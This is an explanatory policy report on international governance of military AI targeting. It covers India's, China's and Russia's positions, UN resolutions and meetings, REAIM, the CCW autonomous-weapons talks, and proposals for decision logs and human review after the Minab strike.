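The statement's wording would allow China many military uses of AI, such as a system that ranks targets for an officer to approve. It objects to algorithms making decisions, and the United States also insists that people make the final decisions. It also objects to "unrestricted" use, without specifying which restrictions would be enough.

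China is working towards systems of this kind. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, which would use big data and AI to find weak points in US forces and direct strikes at them. These reports are a rival's assessment and warrant some caution, but the aim they describe is close to what the United States uses Maven for.

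China and the United States both declined to sign the non-binding declaration at the REAIM summit in February, a few weeks before China's warning. But China was not among the five countries that voted against the UN resolution in November 2025. Its record suggests that it is more willing than the United States to discuss limits, but not much more willing to accept specific ones. The March statement criticised a rival's conduct in a war that China was not fighting, so it is weak evidence of how China would act in a war of its own.

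Israel, which fought alongside the United States, was one of those five. The Cove, an Australian Army website, identifies three policy wordings used by Australia's coalition partners, including the American one. Britain's, from 2022, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American wording, it applies to weapons and does not specify how much involvement is appropriate.

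### The case that existing law is enough

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the US military already complies with all US laws, and that operators and their commanders, rather than the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully. This reflects a reasonable view of the law of war, which governs attacks regardless of the tools used to plan them, so a commander must verify a target whether the recommendation came from Maven, a paper file or a spy.

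General rules also last longer than technical ones. A treaty that defined "AI-based targeting" in 2026 might not cover the systems that armies use in 2030, while the duty to take feasible precautions would still apply. Special rules for AI might encourage commanders to blame the software, or to treat a system's certification as proof that they had taken enough care.

War on the Rocks adds that demands for a human in the loop imply a degree of continuous oversight that even conventional weapons lack. A crew that has fired a missile at a distant target, for example, may be unable to call it back. On this view, the important judgment is made by the person who authorises force beforehand, and existing law already holds that person responsible.

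The Minab strike supports part of this argument. The UN mission reached its findings without needing a new rule on AI. If US forces had verified the target as the law already requires, they would probably have noticed the school.

But the strike also exposed the weakness of relying on a general duty to take "feasible" precautions. That standard does not specify how recent an image must be, and the law of war does not expressly require a log of who last checked it. The US government has kept its findings secret, so outsiders cannot easily establish who failed to do what. A new treaty would not automatically solve this, since governments could still withhold evidence.

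The stronger argument for new rules is that they would make existing duties easier to apply and check. Horowitz supports legislation that makes people central to decisions about force, even though he trusts that the military wants reliable weapons. Congress could require logs and minimum checks without changing what counts as a lawful target, and it could withhold money if the Pentagon did not comply. Rules set by Congress would answer the worry about foreign control, but they would bind only US forces.

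## India's meetings and positions on military AI

In Outlook India, Vidhi Sharma called for India to press for binding international rules, arguing that it could bridge the gap between the major military powers and developing countries worried about technological inequality. Indian officials spoke about military AI at the UN several times in 2026 and repeatedly said that people must stay responsible for it, but their published statements proposed no binding rules on targeting software. The New Delhi meeting that opens Sharma's article was about a different subject.

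### The all-party meeting of 25 March

India's government called the meeting to brief other political parties on the war. Defence Minister Rajnath Singh chaired it at the Parliament House complex, with the home, external affairs and petroleum ministers present, according to News On AIR. Free Press Journal also lists the finance minister and the foreign secretary. No foreign government took part.

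The agenda for the government's all-party meeting was shipping, energy and the safety of Indians abroad. Prime Minister Narendra Modi had already told the upper house of Parliament that nearly ten million Indians live and work in the Gulf, and that many ships with Indian crew were stranded in the Strait of Hormuz, according to his office's website, PMIndia. The government had set up seven groups to plan for fuel, fertiliser and other supplies. At the meeting, ministers said that energy supplies were secure. Business Today's *West Asia Conflict* (2026) reports that External Affairs Minister S. Jaishankar described a conversation between Modi and President Trump, and that at least four ships carrying cooking gas were expected through the strait. Outlook India's *Govt Holds All-Party Meet on West Asia Conflict* reports that opposition leaders called the briefing unsatisfactory and demanded a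 formal debate in both houses.

These accounts do not mention AI, and Sharma also writes that AI targeting was largely undiscussed. She uses the meeting as a contrast and ends by asking whether a government occupied with shipping and gas would also speak up about military AI.

India hosted a large international meeting on AI, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which ended about a week before the war. The summit dealt with civilian uses of AI, especially in poorer countries. Its New Delhi Declaration is about using AI for economic growth and social good, and 89 countries and international organisations had endorsed it by 24 February. India made its statements on military AI in Geneva and New York.

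### What India said before and after the war began

Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri addressed the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 24 February, four days before the first strikes (News On AIR, *Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri stresses India’s commitment to responsible use*, 2026). The Conference exists to negotiate treaties but has not started substantive negotiations for many years. According to the text published by India (2026), Misri called human judgment and oversight essential for reducing the risks of military AI and complying with humanitarian law. He also said that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. The nuclear statement is India's firmest commitment on military AI, because it reserves a specific decision for humans without qualification.

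On 15 June, Ambassador Charanjeet Singh told the UN's meeting on military AI in Geneva that accountability for decisions on force "cannot be transferred to machines", as NDTV reports. He wanted human judgment and oversight "throughout the AI lifecycle". The same day, India hosted a side event to present its framework for evaluating AI in defence.

Kamaljeet Sehrawat, a member of Parliament from the governing party, spoke for India in the First Committee on 21 October. She mentioned the framework and the June meeting, but according to IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026), she spent much of her time on landmines and improvised bombs.

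India's UN ambassador, Harish Parvathaneni, gave the fullest of the later statements to the Security Council on 24 November. He said technology should serve goals that people set, and its use in conflict should be responsible and lawful. He also said states should stop terrorists from misusing it, and it should not deepen inequality between rich and poor countries. On autonomous weapons, he said, "Responsibility for the use of such systems must always rest with humans", according to Webindia123's *India stresses human oversight in AI use during conflicts* (2026).

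However, a person can be responsible for an attack without having controlled it. Suppose a commander launches a drone that picks its own target, and it hits a bus. The commander could be held responsible even though nobody looked at the target before the strike. A rule on responsibility mostly takes effect after an attack, while the veto Sharma wants would take effect before it.

Parvathaneni also called human judgment and oversight essential, but with the qualification "taking into account the operational context and characteristics of the weapons system". Like the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", this does not specify how much judgment is required. Parvathaneni was also speaking about weapons, so the statements by Misri and Singh on military AI in general matter more for software like Maven.

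The war does not seem to have changed India's position much. India's *UNSG Submission*, written for a UN report on military AI, has a sentence on human judgment and oversight almost identical to Misri's. Press reports of the later statements contain no Indian criticism of how US forces chose targets in Iran.

### How the evaluation framework works

Indian officials repeatedly cite the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework. General Anil Chauhan, the chief of defence staff, launched it on 17 October 2024 with Samir Kamat, head of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), which develops military technology for the government. DRDO's Scientific Analysis Group wrote the framework.

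It has three layers, according to IndiaAI, a government website. The top layer consists of five principles, the second of criteria for judging whether a system meets them, and the third of guidelines listing measures that developers can take at each stage of building a system to meet the criteria. Developers are supposed to use the guidelines as they build, and evaluators use the same structure to assess the result. The assessment is "risk-based", which normally means that a system gets closer scrutiny if its failure would do more harm.

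The table applies the principles to a model that detects vehicles in drone video. The checks are invented examples, not items from the guidelines.

| Principle | A possible check |
|---|---|
| Reliability and robustness | Does the model still recognise army trucks in dust, at night or under netting? |
| Safety and security | Can an enemy tamper with the training images, or fool the model with a painted pattern? |
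| Transparency | Can the user see which part of the image led to the label? |
| Fairness | Does the model mistake civilian vehicles for military ones more often in some regions than in others? |
| Privacy | Did the developers keep footage of people's homes that they did not need? |

A model that passed these checks would be better than an unchecked one, but the five principles do not include human control or legal accountability, both of which Indian diplomats call essential. The detailed criteria may cover parts of both. For instance, transparency helps a reviewer question a recommendation, but it does not give the reviewer the authority to stop a strike.

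It is also unclear how independent the evaluators are. Suma Varughese, a DRDO director general, said at the launch that DRDO would play a key role in implementing the framework. She also mentioned a second set of guidelines, for verifying and validating AI systems. DRDO also builds AI for the armed forces. In February 2026, a DRDO official said it was putting AI into almost everything it develops where there are data to analyse, according to NewKerala's *DRDO Chief Urges Indigenous AI for Defence, Warns Against Foreign Dependence*. So the organisation that wrote the standard may be applying it to its own products. A team that is late with a product has an incentive to pass it, though many engineering organisations test their own work competently.

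In an outside assessment, *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Gowri (2025) of the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies writes that ETAI provides criteria for the whole development life cycle. These criteria apply earlier and more broadly than a single check at the time of purchase. Gowri also recommends repeated assessments after deployment to catch anomalies and situations missing from the original data, which suggests that existing practice does not reliably include such assessments.

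The ETAI framework is also not legally binding. Gowri finds that India governs defence AI through internal practice rather than legislation, with no explicit enforceable rules or statutory penalties. A military can still order its staff to follow a non-statutory standard, and contracts might be the simplest way to enforce this one. India's procurement rules already have a chapter that covers AI projects. The defence ministry revised the rules in April 2024, six months before ETAI's launch, and could amend them to require suppliers to pass an ETAI evaluation before they are paid.

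In the invented example of Record 4471, a database still lists a clinic as a depot. Evaluators applying the framework could miss this error. They might test the targeting software thoroughly and find it reliable, secure and transparent, but nobody would have asked them to examine the database. To catch the error, they would need a criterion for the age of target data, and somebody would have to keep applying it after the software entered service.

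Gowri also treats human approval as temporary. In her account, forces start by keeping a human in the loop. As a system matures, people only supervise it and step in when necessary, and once forces trust its performance enough, it can run with minimal human intervention. This is one researcher's view, not government policy. It is hard to reconcile with Singh's statement in Geneva, but the five principles do not rule it out.

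### Did India co-sponsor the June meeting?

Sehrawat told the First Committee that India was a co-sponsor of the June exchanges. NDTV also calls India a co-sponsor and reports that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs convened the session with the Netherlands and South Korea.

India's claim could mean two things. One is that India co-sponsored the December 2025 General Assembly resolution under which the meeting took place. It almost certainly was not a co-sponsor, at least when the First Committee voted. The Assembly's rules do not let sponsors explain their vote on their own proposal, and India explained its vote on this one. India also abstained on two paragraphs, including the first operative one, which would be odd for a sponsor.

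India may instead have sponsored the event, for example with money or diplomatic support. No source independent of the Indian government clearly confirms this. Klare names only the UN office as the organiser, and Small Wars Journal (2026) traces the meeting to the resolution. India did vote for the resolution that created the meeting, speak there and hold a side event. Its claim to have co-sponsored the meeting is plausible, but even if true, it would not show that India supports binding rules, because the exchanges were informal and the resolution did not require a treaty.

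### India's votes and the REAIM declaration

In 2023, India was one of four countries that voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, along with Belarus, Mali and Russia. It abstained in 2024 and voted in favour in 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the number of states that supported the 2026 resolution, but that total does not show how India voted.

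The 2024 resolution set up consultations in New York, outside the CCW. India (2024) objected that parallel processes duplicate effort and resources, and that the CCW's expert group was already dealing with the full range of concerns, so it abstained on two operative paragraphs. It also voted against one preambular paragraph for referring to "contentious concepts on which there is no agreement", and against another because it did not think human rights law and criminal law were matters for the First Committee.

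A year later, India (2025) thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns. It repeated that the CCW was the right forum and noted that the expert group was working on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", meaning that the result might or might not be a treaty. Stop Killer Robots was disappointed by the 2025 text, which it called a modest resolution that tried to show support for the expert group's mandate and did not launch treaty negotiations. India could accept the text for much the same reason, so it changed from abstention to support at least partly because the wording had moved closer to its position.

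India says it prefers the CCW as a forum because it balances military necessity with humanitarian concerns. Any party to the CCW can block a proposal, and Human Rights Watch (2024) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using this power to stop talks on a binding instrument. Requiring all the main military powers to agree may produce rules that they will follow, but it also lets a country endorse negotiations while preventing them from reaching a result. In November 2026, the CCW's parties left open whether future measures would be legally binding, which CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

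India has been more willing to support the resolutions on military AI, which cover decision support as well as weapons. It supported the 2024 resolution and voted for its successor in 2025. But India (2025) abstained on two paragraphs and stated that it rejects any duties under human rights law in wartime, even where forces use AI.

The International Court of Justice has held since 1996 that human rights law continues to apply in war, although humanitarian law decides many questions about the use of force. If India's view prevailed, a treaty could still require accurate target data, but Human Rights Watch would find it much harder to argue that using phone records from mass surveillance is prohibited. Indian forces might still respect privacy because it is one of ETAI's principles, but the government could change that policy.

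India also did not sign the declaration at the REAIM summit in February, although it was voluntary. Singh's speech in June suggests why. He warned that the growing number of initiatives among groups of states carried a "real risk of fragmentation" and competing rules, and said these initiatives should support established multilateral processes rather than replace them. His warning applies to REAIM, which a group of governments runs outside the UN. The argument has some merit, since a state facing several sets of voluntary principles can pick the weakest. But signing the declaration would not have stopped India from working on stronger rules in June.

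### India's position and Sharma's demands

The table compares Sharma's demands with what India has said or done.

| Outlook India's demand | India's position | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Binding international norms | Supports efforts to "appropriately regulate" military AI, and CCW work on an instrument of undecided legal force | Partial |
| Oversight of training, updates and use | Wants human oversight throughout the life cycle, but its own framework has no statutory force | Close in wording, weaker in practice |
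| Decision logs that auditors can read | Lists transparency as a principle, with no public commitment to logs | Slight |
| A human veto with real effect | Wants human judgment and oversight, and reserves nuclear decisions for humans | Clear only for nuclear weapons |
| Enforcement | Wants regulation to respect "national jurisdiction and competence" | Almost none |

India's position is closest to Sharma's on the life cycle of AI systems. Singh's phrase covers training and updates as well as the moment of attack, and India has at least written down how developers should check a system as they build it. A government could use that text as a first draft of an international proposal.

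India has the technical means to keep targeting logs but has not promised to do so. Gowri recommends that defence agencies use digital signatures, and cryptographic hashes to detect unauthorised changes to data, mainly so that they can share data securely. The same methods would let an inspector confirm that nobody had edited a targeting log after a strike. Parvathaneni warned the Security Council that "incomplete, inaccurate, or deliberately manipulated data" can undermine decisions. This is part of the case for logs, because investigators can trace such data much more easily if somebody has recorded where it came from.

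The two differ most on enforcement. Respect for national jurisdiction is compatible with a treaty, since states can agree to carry out a shared duty through their own courts and inspectors. It is hard to reconcile with a foreign inspector reading Indian target files. But Sharma does not say who would enforce her norms either, so a version with only national inspectors might satisfy both.

### Access, stigma and security

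India gives several reasons for its caution, and they don't all count against Sharma's proposals.

India worries most often about access to technology. Parvathaneni criticised export controls and licensing that widen the technology gap, and a "tendency to treat countries of the Global South as mere consumers", according to IANS's *India warns against terrorists deploying emerging technologies* (2026). In the same debate, UN Secretary-General António Guterres similarly said that most states have had little say in the AI that will shape their futures. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, supplier countries formed a group to control nuclear exports, and restrictions on technology for India lasted for decades. This history gives Indian officials good reason to suspect that a safety regime could become a way of keeping technology from latecomers.

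But a duty to log one's own strikes would not require anyone to withhold chips or models from India. The access argument is stronger against treaties that work through export controls. A related argument about resources does apply to Sharma's demands. Thorough testing can take thousands of correctly labelled sites, and a real veto needs enough trained reviewers. Gowri notes that India has less money and fewer skilled people for defence AI than some other countries, and India's submission asks that regulation take "relevant national capacities" into account. Drafters could address this concern with shared test data or help with training, without dropping the standard.

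India also wants states to avoid stigmatising AI, so its submission says that rules should cover applications and uses rather than the technology or its components. On 29 October, Parvathaneni said at the Security Council that AI analysis of satellite images, radar and ship-tracking data can help detect suspicious activity at sea, according to IANS's *AI, maritime security priorities in India's pursuit of UNSC election* (2026). Much the same methods can find a missile launcher for a target list, so a ban on the methods would stop both uses, while a rule on targeting would still allow maritime surveillance.

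This is a good principle for drafting, but it gives India no reason to reject Sharma's rules, which all concern how forces use software. Even the moratorium Human Rights Watch wants would apply to targeting decisions, not to computer vision in general. India's submission also supports the view that AI could improve compliance with humanitarian law. If it does, records showing the improvement would be the best answer to the stigma.

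Security is probably the weightiest reason, though Indian diplomats are more discreet about it. The submission refers to the right of self-defence and says that discussion must be "anchored in military reality". In *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*, George (2025), a senior foreign ministry official, more bluntly accused a country in India's neighbourhood, evidently Pakistan, of sponsoring terrorism for decades under the cover of nuclear weapons. India also has a long disputed border with China, which is developing military AI. A government in that position will not want to give up a faster targeting system unless its neighbours do too.

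The right of self-defence affects when a state may fight but does not relax the rules on how it fights. India accepts this, since it says distinction, proportionality and precaution apply fully to military AI. Its neighbours' nuclear weapons are also a reason for careful human review. If software mistook a nuclear-capable missile battery for an ordinary one and an officer approved the strike in 20 seconds, the other side might see the strike as an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

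India's record on landmines suggests that it might accept binding technical requirements for military AI. It has stayed out of the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines and abstains on the yearly resolution supporting it, citing the defence needs of states with long borders. But it joined the CCW's protocol on mines, which restricts mines and sets binding technical requirements for them without banning them all. India could have blocked those requirements in the CCW. It says that it has stopped producing mines that detectors cannot find, has made all its anti-personnel mines detectable, and observes a moratorium on exporting them.

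A duty to keep logs is more like the rule on detectable mines than like a ban, because it lets an army keep the tool but requires a feature that limits the harm. India could propose such a duty without abandoning its arguments about access or stigma. But the CCW's expert group deals with autonomous weapons, so an agreement there would probably not cover decision-support software, and India has not publicly asked the group to take it up.

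Some Indian experts want their government to act faster on military AI. Sujan Chinoy, who heads the defence institute MP-IDSA, told a forum in Beijing in September that AI shortens the time for decisions and creates vulnerabilities that require urgent global norms, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Expert Urges Global Norms for Military AI Ahead of Battlefield Deployment* (2026). He was not announcing government policy. However, India has made AI a priority in its campaign for a Security Council seat in 2028 and 2029. Before the vote in 2027, other governments can ask whether India would support mandatory logs or a minimum time for human review.

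## United Nations talks on military AI

A government that wanted mandatory logs for targeting software could propose them in the UN General Assembly's talks on military AI. These are separate from the talks on autonomous weapons and also cover software like Maven. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* lists decision support among the technology's uses. The Assembly first took up the subject in 2024. Before that, smaller groups of states had discussed it outside the UN, including at the REAIM summits, the latest of which took place a few weeks before the Iran war.

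### The declaration from A Coruña

The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, about five months later than planned, and produced a voluntary document called "Pathways to Action". Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported that 35 of about 80 states had signed when the summit closed. By 26 February, 40 of 85 had signed, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. More than 50 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's document in 2023. More than 60, including the United States but not China, endorsed the second in 2024, and neither country endorsed the third.

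The document draws on the work of the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that the first summit set up. The commission made five core recommendations in September 2025, and the states in A Coruña took up two of them. They supported basing military AI on international law and ethical principles, and adopting national policies that keep people responsible throughout a system's life cycle. A military could follow both recommendations and still give its reviewers too little time. The states left out a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts to share knowledge. RSIS described these omissions as unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals and new forums cost money to run.

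RSIS attributes the drop in support to the delay and to Washington's worsened relations with both Beijing and Europe. It rejects the idea that the UN talks drew states away, because the Netherlands and South Korea lead both efforts. That shows the two countries did not intend the efforts to compete, but some governments may still have seen less need to sign a summit declaration once the UN was discussing the same subject. India has complained about overlapping initiatives, and GCSP counts their fragmentation among the obstacles to common rules. The summit ended with no indication of whether there would be a fourth.

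### Two resolutions before the war

In October 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea submitted a draft resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (United Nations, 2024), to the General Assembly's First Committee. It had 22 sponsors, including the United States, and the Assembly adopted it that December as resolution 79/239. The resolution requested that Secretary-General António Guterres collect governments' views on military AI in areas other than autonomous weapons, which gave decision-support software its own place on the UN's agenda.

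Guterres published the results in June 2025, in a report with the same title as the resolution. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, count 49 submissions, 31 of them from states. A similar exercise on autonomous weapons a year earlier had drawn submissions from 73 states, and Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin suggest that governments have thought less about the rest of military AI. States told Guterres that AI could improve precision and make fewer errors than people, but also warned that it could shorten the time for targeting decisions, weaken human control and cause unintended escalation. One of their eleven priorities for further talks was AI that directly supports combat operations. Guterres recommended that states take steps towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI.

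In resolution 80/58 of 1 December 2025, the General Assembly ordered a single three-day meeting in Geneva in 2026. According to UNODA, which had to support the meeting, states were to discuss Guterres's report, proposals for rules and what to do next. The meeting was open to all member and observer states, the ICRC, academics, campaigners and companies. After the meeting, UNODA had to give the First Committee a written factual summary.

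The Assembly adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, while Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. In about a year, the United States went from sponsoring the resolution to opposing it because it was concerned that the talks could lead to global controls.

Governments that supported the resolution committed to very little. The Dutch delegate told the First Committee that the sponsors "do not presume a fixed endpoint", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. This helps explain why 167 states voted for the resolution but only 40 endorsed the A Coruña document two months later.

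A more specific text passed on the same day with much less support, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. It demanded that states keep human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The United Nations lists France, Britain, Russia and the United States among the opponents. Some of them may have objected to the text's reference to the total elimination of nuclear weapons rather than to the requirement for human control. Still, a resolution that required logs of targeting decisions would probably also lose votes among the states that would have the most decisions to record.

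Russia gave the longest list of objections to the talks. Its delegate told the First Committee that "responsible use" was a Western concept whose criteria, such as "human-centred" and "trustworthy", do not come from humanitarian law. He also argued that the text exaggerated the risks, since AI could reduce errors, and that the UN Disarmament Commission could discuss the subject at no extra cost. The point about vocabulary is fair, since a lawyer would find "feasible precautions" easier to apply than "trustworthy". But the Disarmament Commission works by consensus in practice, so moving the talks there would have let Russia block any result.

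Belarus complained that the resolution did not define its key terms or distinguish between kinds of weapons. These omissions are a weakness if the talks ever turn to drafting rules, but they also let the talks include Maven, which a narrower mandate on weapons might leave out.

Iran abstained, less than four months before US forces used AI to help choose targets on its territory. Its delegate said it would be "premature to claim" that international law, including humanitarian law, fully applied to AI. He wanted a comprehensive study first and worried that a few countries would monopolise the technology. Iran's doubts do not weaken the legal case over the Minab school, because that case does not depend on the use of AI.

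### Three days in Geneva

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, and Klare describes them as the first UN gathering on this subject. Government and academic experts briefed the participants on how armed forces use AI, and Klare lists Maven's use in Iran among the applications. He calls Maven an automatic targeting system and mentions decision support separately, although US commanders say people made the final decisions. If diplomats used the labels the same way, a ban on "automatic" targeting might appear to cover Maven, but a government could argue that it did not because people made the final decisions.

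Many delegations and campaigners raised concerns about rushed decisions, AI errors, civilian deaths, unintended escalation and compliance with humanitarian law. Most of the discussion was about conventional war, but many participants insisted that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The United States stayed away, so other governments could discuss the strikes on Iran but had no US representative to explain how long the military's reviewers had spent on each target or what Maven had shown them. Russia attended, although it had voted against holding the meeting.

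In the session on possible responses, the strongest option was a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems. Weaker ones included exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. The options differ in how much they would restrict and in whether they would be binding. A state that took the pledge seriously might have to stop using Maven to recommend human targets, while a binding treaty that required only decision logs would let the same state keep using Maven.

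States could also combine the two approaches over time. They might begin by exchanging information on how they review targeting software, as France has proposed for weapons reviews in general. If several states already keep similar logs, they could write the common elements into a voluntary standard, and later into a binding one. This would be slow, and the first states to join would probably be those that already take the most care.

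Participants did not agree on any of the options, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures. In November its delegate had predicted that the meeting might just repeat well-known positions, as he said UN consultations on autonomous weapons had done in May 2025. The meeting did partly repeat known positions, including Russia's. But most participants thought further talks would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states use the following months to consider next steps for the Assembly's autumn session.

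### The October resolution

South Korea and the Netherlands proposed a third resolution that autumn. The First Committee adopted it on 30 October 2026 with 171 votes in favour, according to Nguyen's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), published on a South Korean government website. The other 22 of the UN's 193 members voted against, abstained or missed the vote. The previous year's resolution received 166 votes in favour in the same committee.

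The main new element is a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. The phrase suggests something more organised than June's informal exchanges, though not a negotiation. It is closer to the permanent forum that the Global Commission recommended and that states left out of the A Coruña document. It also keeps the language of "responsible" use, which Russia and Iran had objected to the year before.

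Nguyen's statement that the United Nations has adopted the resolution is slightly premature, because only the First Committee has voted on it. The committee sends its texts to the full General Assembly, which voted on the two earlier resolutions in December. It would be very unusual for the Assembly to reject a resolution that the committee passed by such a large majority.

The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, started a forum in the same month. It is part of a new centre on AI, peace and security and is meant to bring together people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the institute's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do. He said the centre had received money from all five major nuclear powers. These include the United States and Russia,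 which both oppose a process that might lead to rules on military AI.

UNIDIR is also writing voluntary guidelines for companies that supply military AI. These could be useful for targeting software, because suppliers decide what a reviewer sees on the screen. The guidelines could encourage suppliers to include the kind of checks from the start that Palantir added only after the Minab strike. Companies could ignore the guidelines, but a defence ministry could make following them a condition of its contracts.

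### What the war changed

The UN General Assembly ordered the June meeting three months before the first strike, so it was not called in response to the war. On 12 February, also before the war, UNIDIR (2026) announced its own conference for the two days after the meeting. The table separates plans made before the war from what came later.

| Step | Origin | Connection with the war |
|---|---|---|
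| Geneva exchanges in June, with a summary for the First Committee | Resolution of 1 December 2025 | Already ordered |
| UNIDIR's guidelines for companies | Presented in A Coruña in February 2026 | Already under way |
| Campaigners' calls to halt AI-based targeting | March to June 2026 | New since the war began |
| "Structured dialogue" | Resolution of 30 October 2026 | Unclear, as the sponsors had already planned a step-by-step process |

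States had warned Guterres in 2025 that AI could leave less time for targeting decisions. At the meeting a year later, they could cite the first day of the Iran campaign and the Minab strike. Commentators also cited the war. In *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, Pearson cites the killing of Khamenei to argue that military AI is now in operational use, and sees its use with little human oversight as a test of multilateralism's credibility.

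There is much less evidence that the war changed governments' positions. Russia still opposed binding rules, and the United States, which had voted against the meeting, did not attend it. Two days before the war, RSIS wrote that states appeared to have lost momentum and that the June meeting might revive it. The five additional votes in October are consistent with a modest revival, but they could all have come from delegations that missed the vote in 2025.

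Other events were drawing attention to AI by then. ABC News reports that AI's risks were a major topic in national leaders' speeches at the UN in September, when a proposal emerged for the United States and China to alert each other to AI threats to national security. Geiss described a "growing realization" that it was time to act, including on military AI. He was speaking about AI's capabilities and potential impact in general, so his remark is weak evidence of the Iran war's effect.

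### What a non-binding resolution can do

The General Assembly can instruct the UN's own staff, but on matters such as military AI it can only make recommendations to states. In Resolution 80/58, it made recommendations to states but gave instructions only to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), so the United States broke no rule by not attending the talks. The Assembly also could not have ordered the United States to release its findings on Minab.

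The Security Council can bind states, but Russia and the United States can each veto its resolutions. When the Council debated AI and drones in war on 24 November 2026, Guterres said that "killer robots must have no place in our future" (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). A ban on such weapons would not cover Maven.

A recommendation can still be useful if governments choose to follow it. In 1991 the Assembly set up the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which states voluntarily report the tanks, aircraft and other major weapons they import and export. The Assembly could create a similar register for military AI. States might report whether they review targeting software, whether they keep logs and how often they update target data, without naming any targets. Voluntary reporting has limits, though. Participation in the arms register has fallen well below its peak, and nobody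 can force a state to report.

Resolutions can also affect customary law, which binds states that never signed a treaty. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that such resolutions can be evidence that a customary rule exists or is emerging. The wording has to express a rule, which a call for dialogue does not, and the court also looks at how states voted. A resolution declaring that attackers must check the age of their target data would be better evidence, but votes against it by the United States, Israel and Russia would weaken that evidence.

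The Assembly can also start negotiations on a treaty and adopt the result by majority vote. It did this with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. In December 2006 it asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on such a treaty, and only the United States voted against. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked agreement at the final negotiating conference in March 2013, so supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. The treaty binds only states that join it. Russia never signed, and the United States signed but did not ratify.

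The talks on military AI also began with a request for views, in December 2024. At the same pace, they would produce a treaty in the spring of 2031. But the 2006 request was explicitly aimed at a treaty, while the sponsors of the AI talks have deliberately left the intended outcome open.

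## Treaty talks on autonomous weapons

States began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2014, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by 2026. In September 2026 an expert group agreed on a definition and a set of possible rules. In November the CCW's parties had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty, but they agreed only to keep drafting until 2028. The rules would probably not apply to Maven as long as a person approves each strike, though this is more open to dispute under the new definition than under earlier drafts.

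### How one country can block a treaty

The CCW, adopted in 1980, is a framework treaty. Almost all its rules on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, are in five protocols. Each party chooses which protocols to accept, but must accept at least two. A protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that accepted it.

Before any state can accept a protocol, however, the parties have to adopt it by consensus, which means that no party formally objects. A party can object to the expert group's report, to the decision at an annual meeting or five-yearly review conference on what happens next, or to the final text.

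The expert group's official name is the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, or GGE on LAWS. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the chair kept updating, records the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A government could therefore accept a paragraph in March and reopen it in September.

Russia and the United States have a reason to veto a protocol at an early stage, even though neither would have to join it. Other governments could use the protocol as a standard for judging Russian or American weapons, and if enough states followed it, it could help create customary law.

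The consensus rule has sometimes worked well. In 1995 the parties banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all accepted the ban. But the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in the past 30 years, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The parties adopted a binding protocol in 2003, though it deals mainly with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

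### The expert group's September report

In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group had to do this by consensus (UN, 2025). In 2026 it met for ten days over two sessions. According to UNODA, the chair circulated a draft report on 7 July, suggested changes to the definition on 31 August and circulated a revised draft on 3 September. The group adopted its report the next day.

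Paragraph 25 of the report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ..." that can identify, select and engage a target in a way that causes death, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Diplomats call this definition a "characterization". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the lawyer Aurel Sari on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, quotes it and examines its wording.

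ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July draft of the proposed rules. The draft prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. For example, a commander could not release a drone to search for and attack trucks over a city unless the commander could foresee which kinds of truck it would hit.

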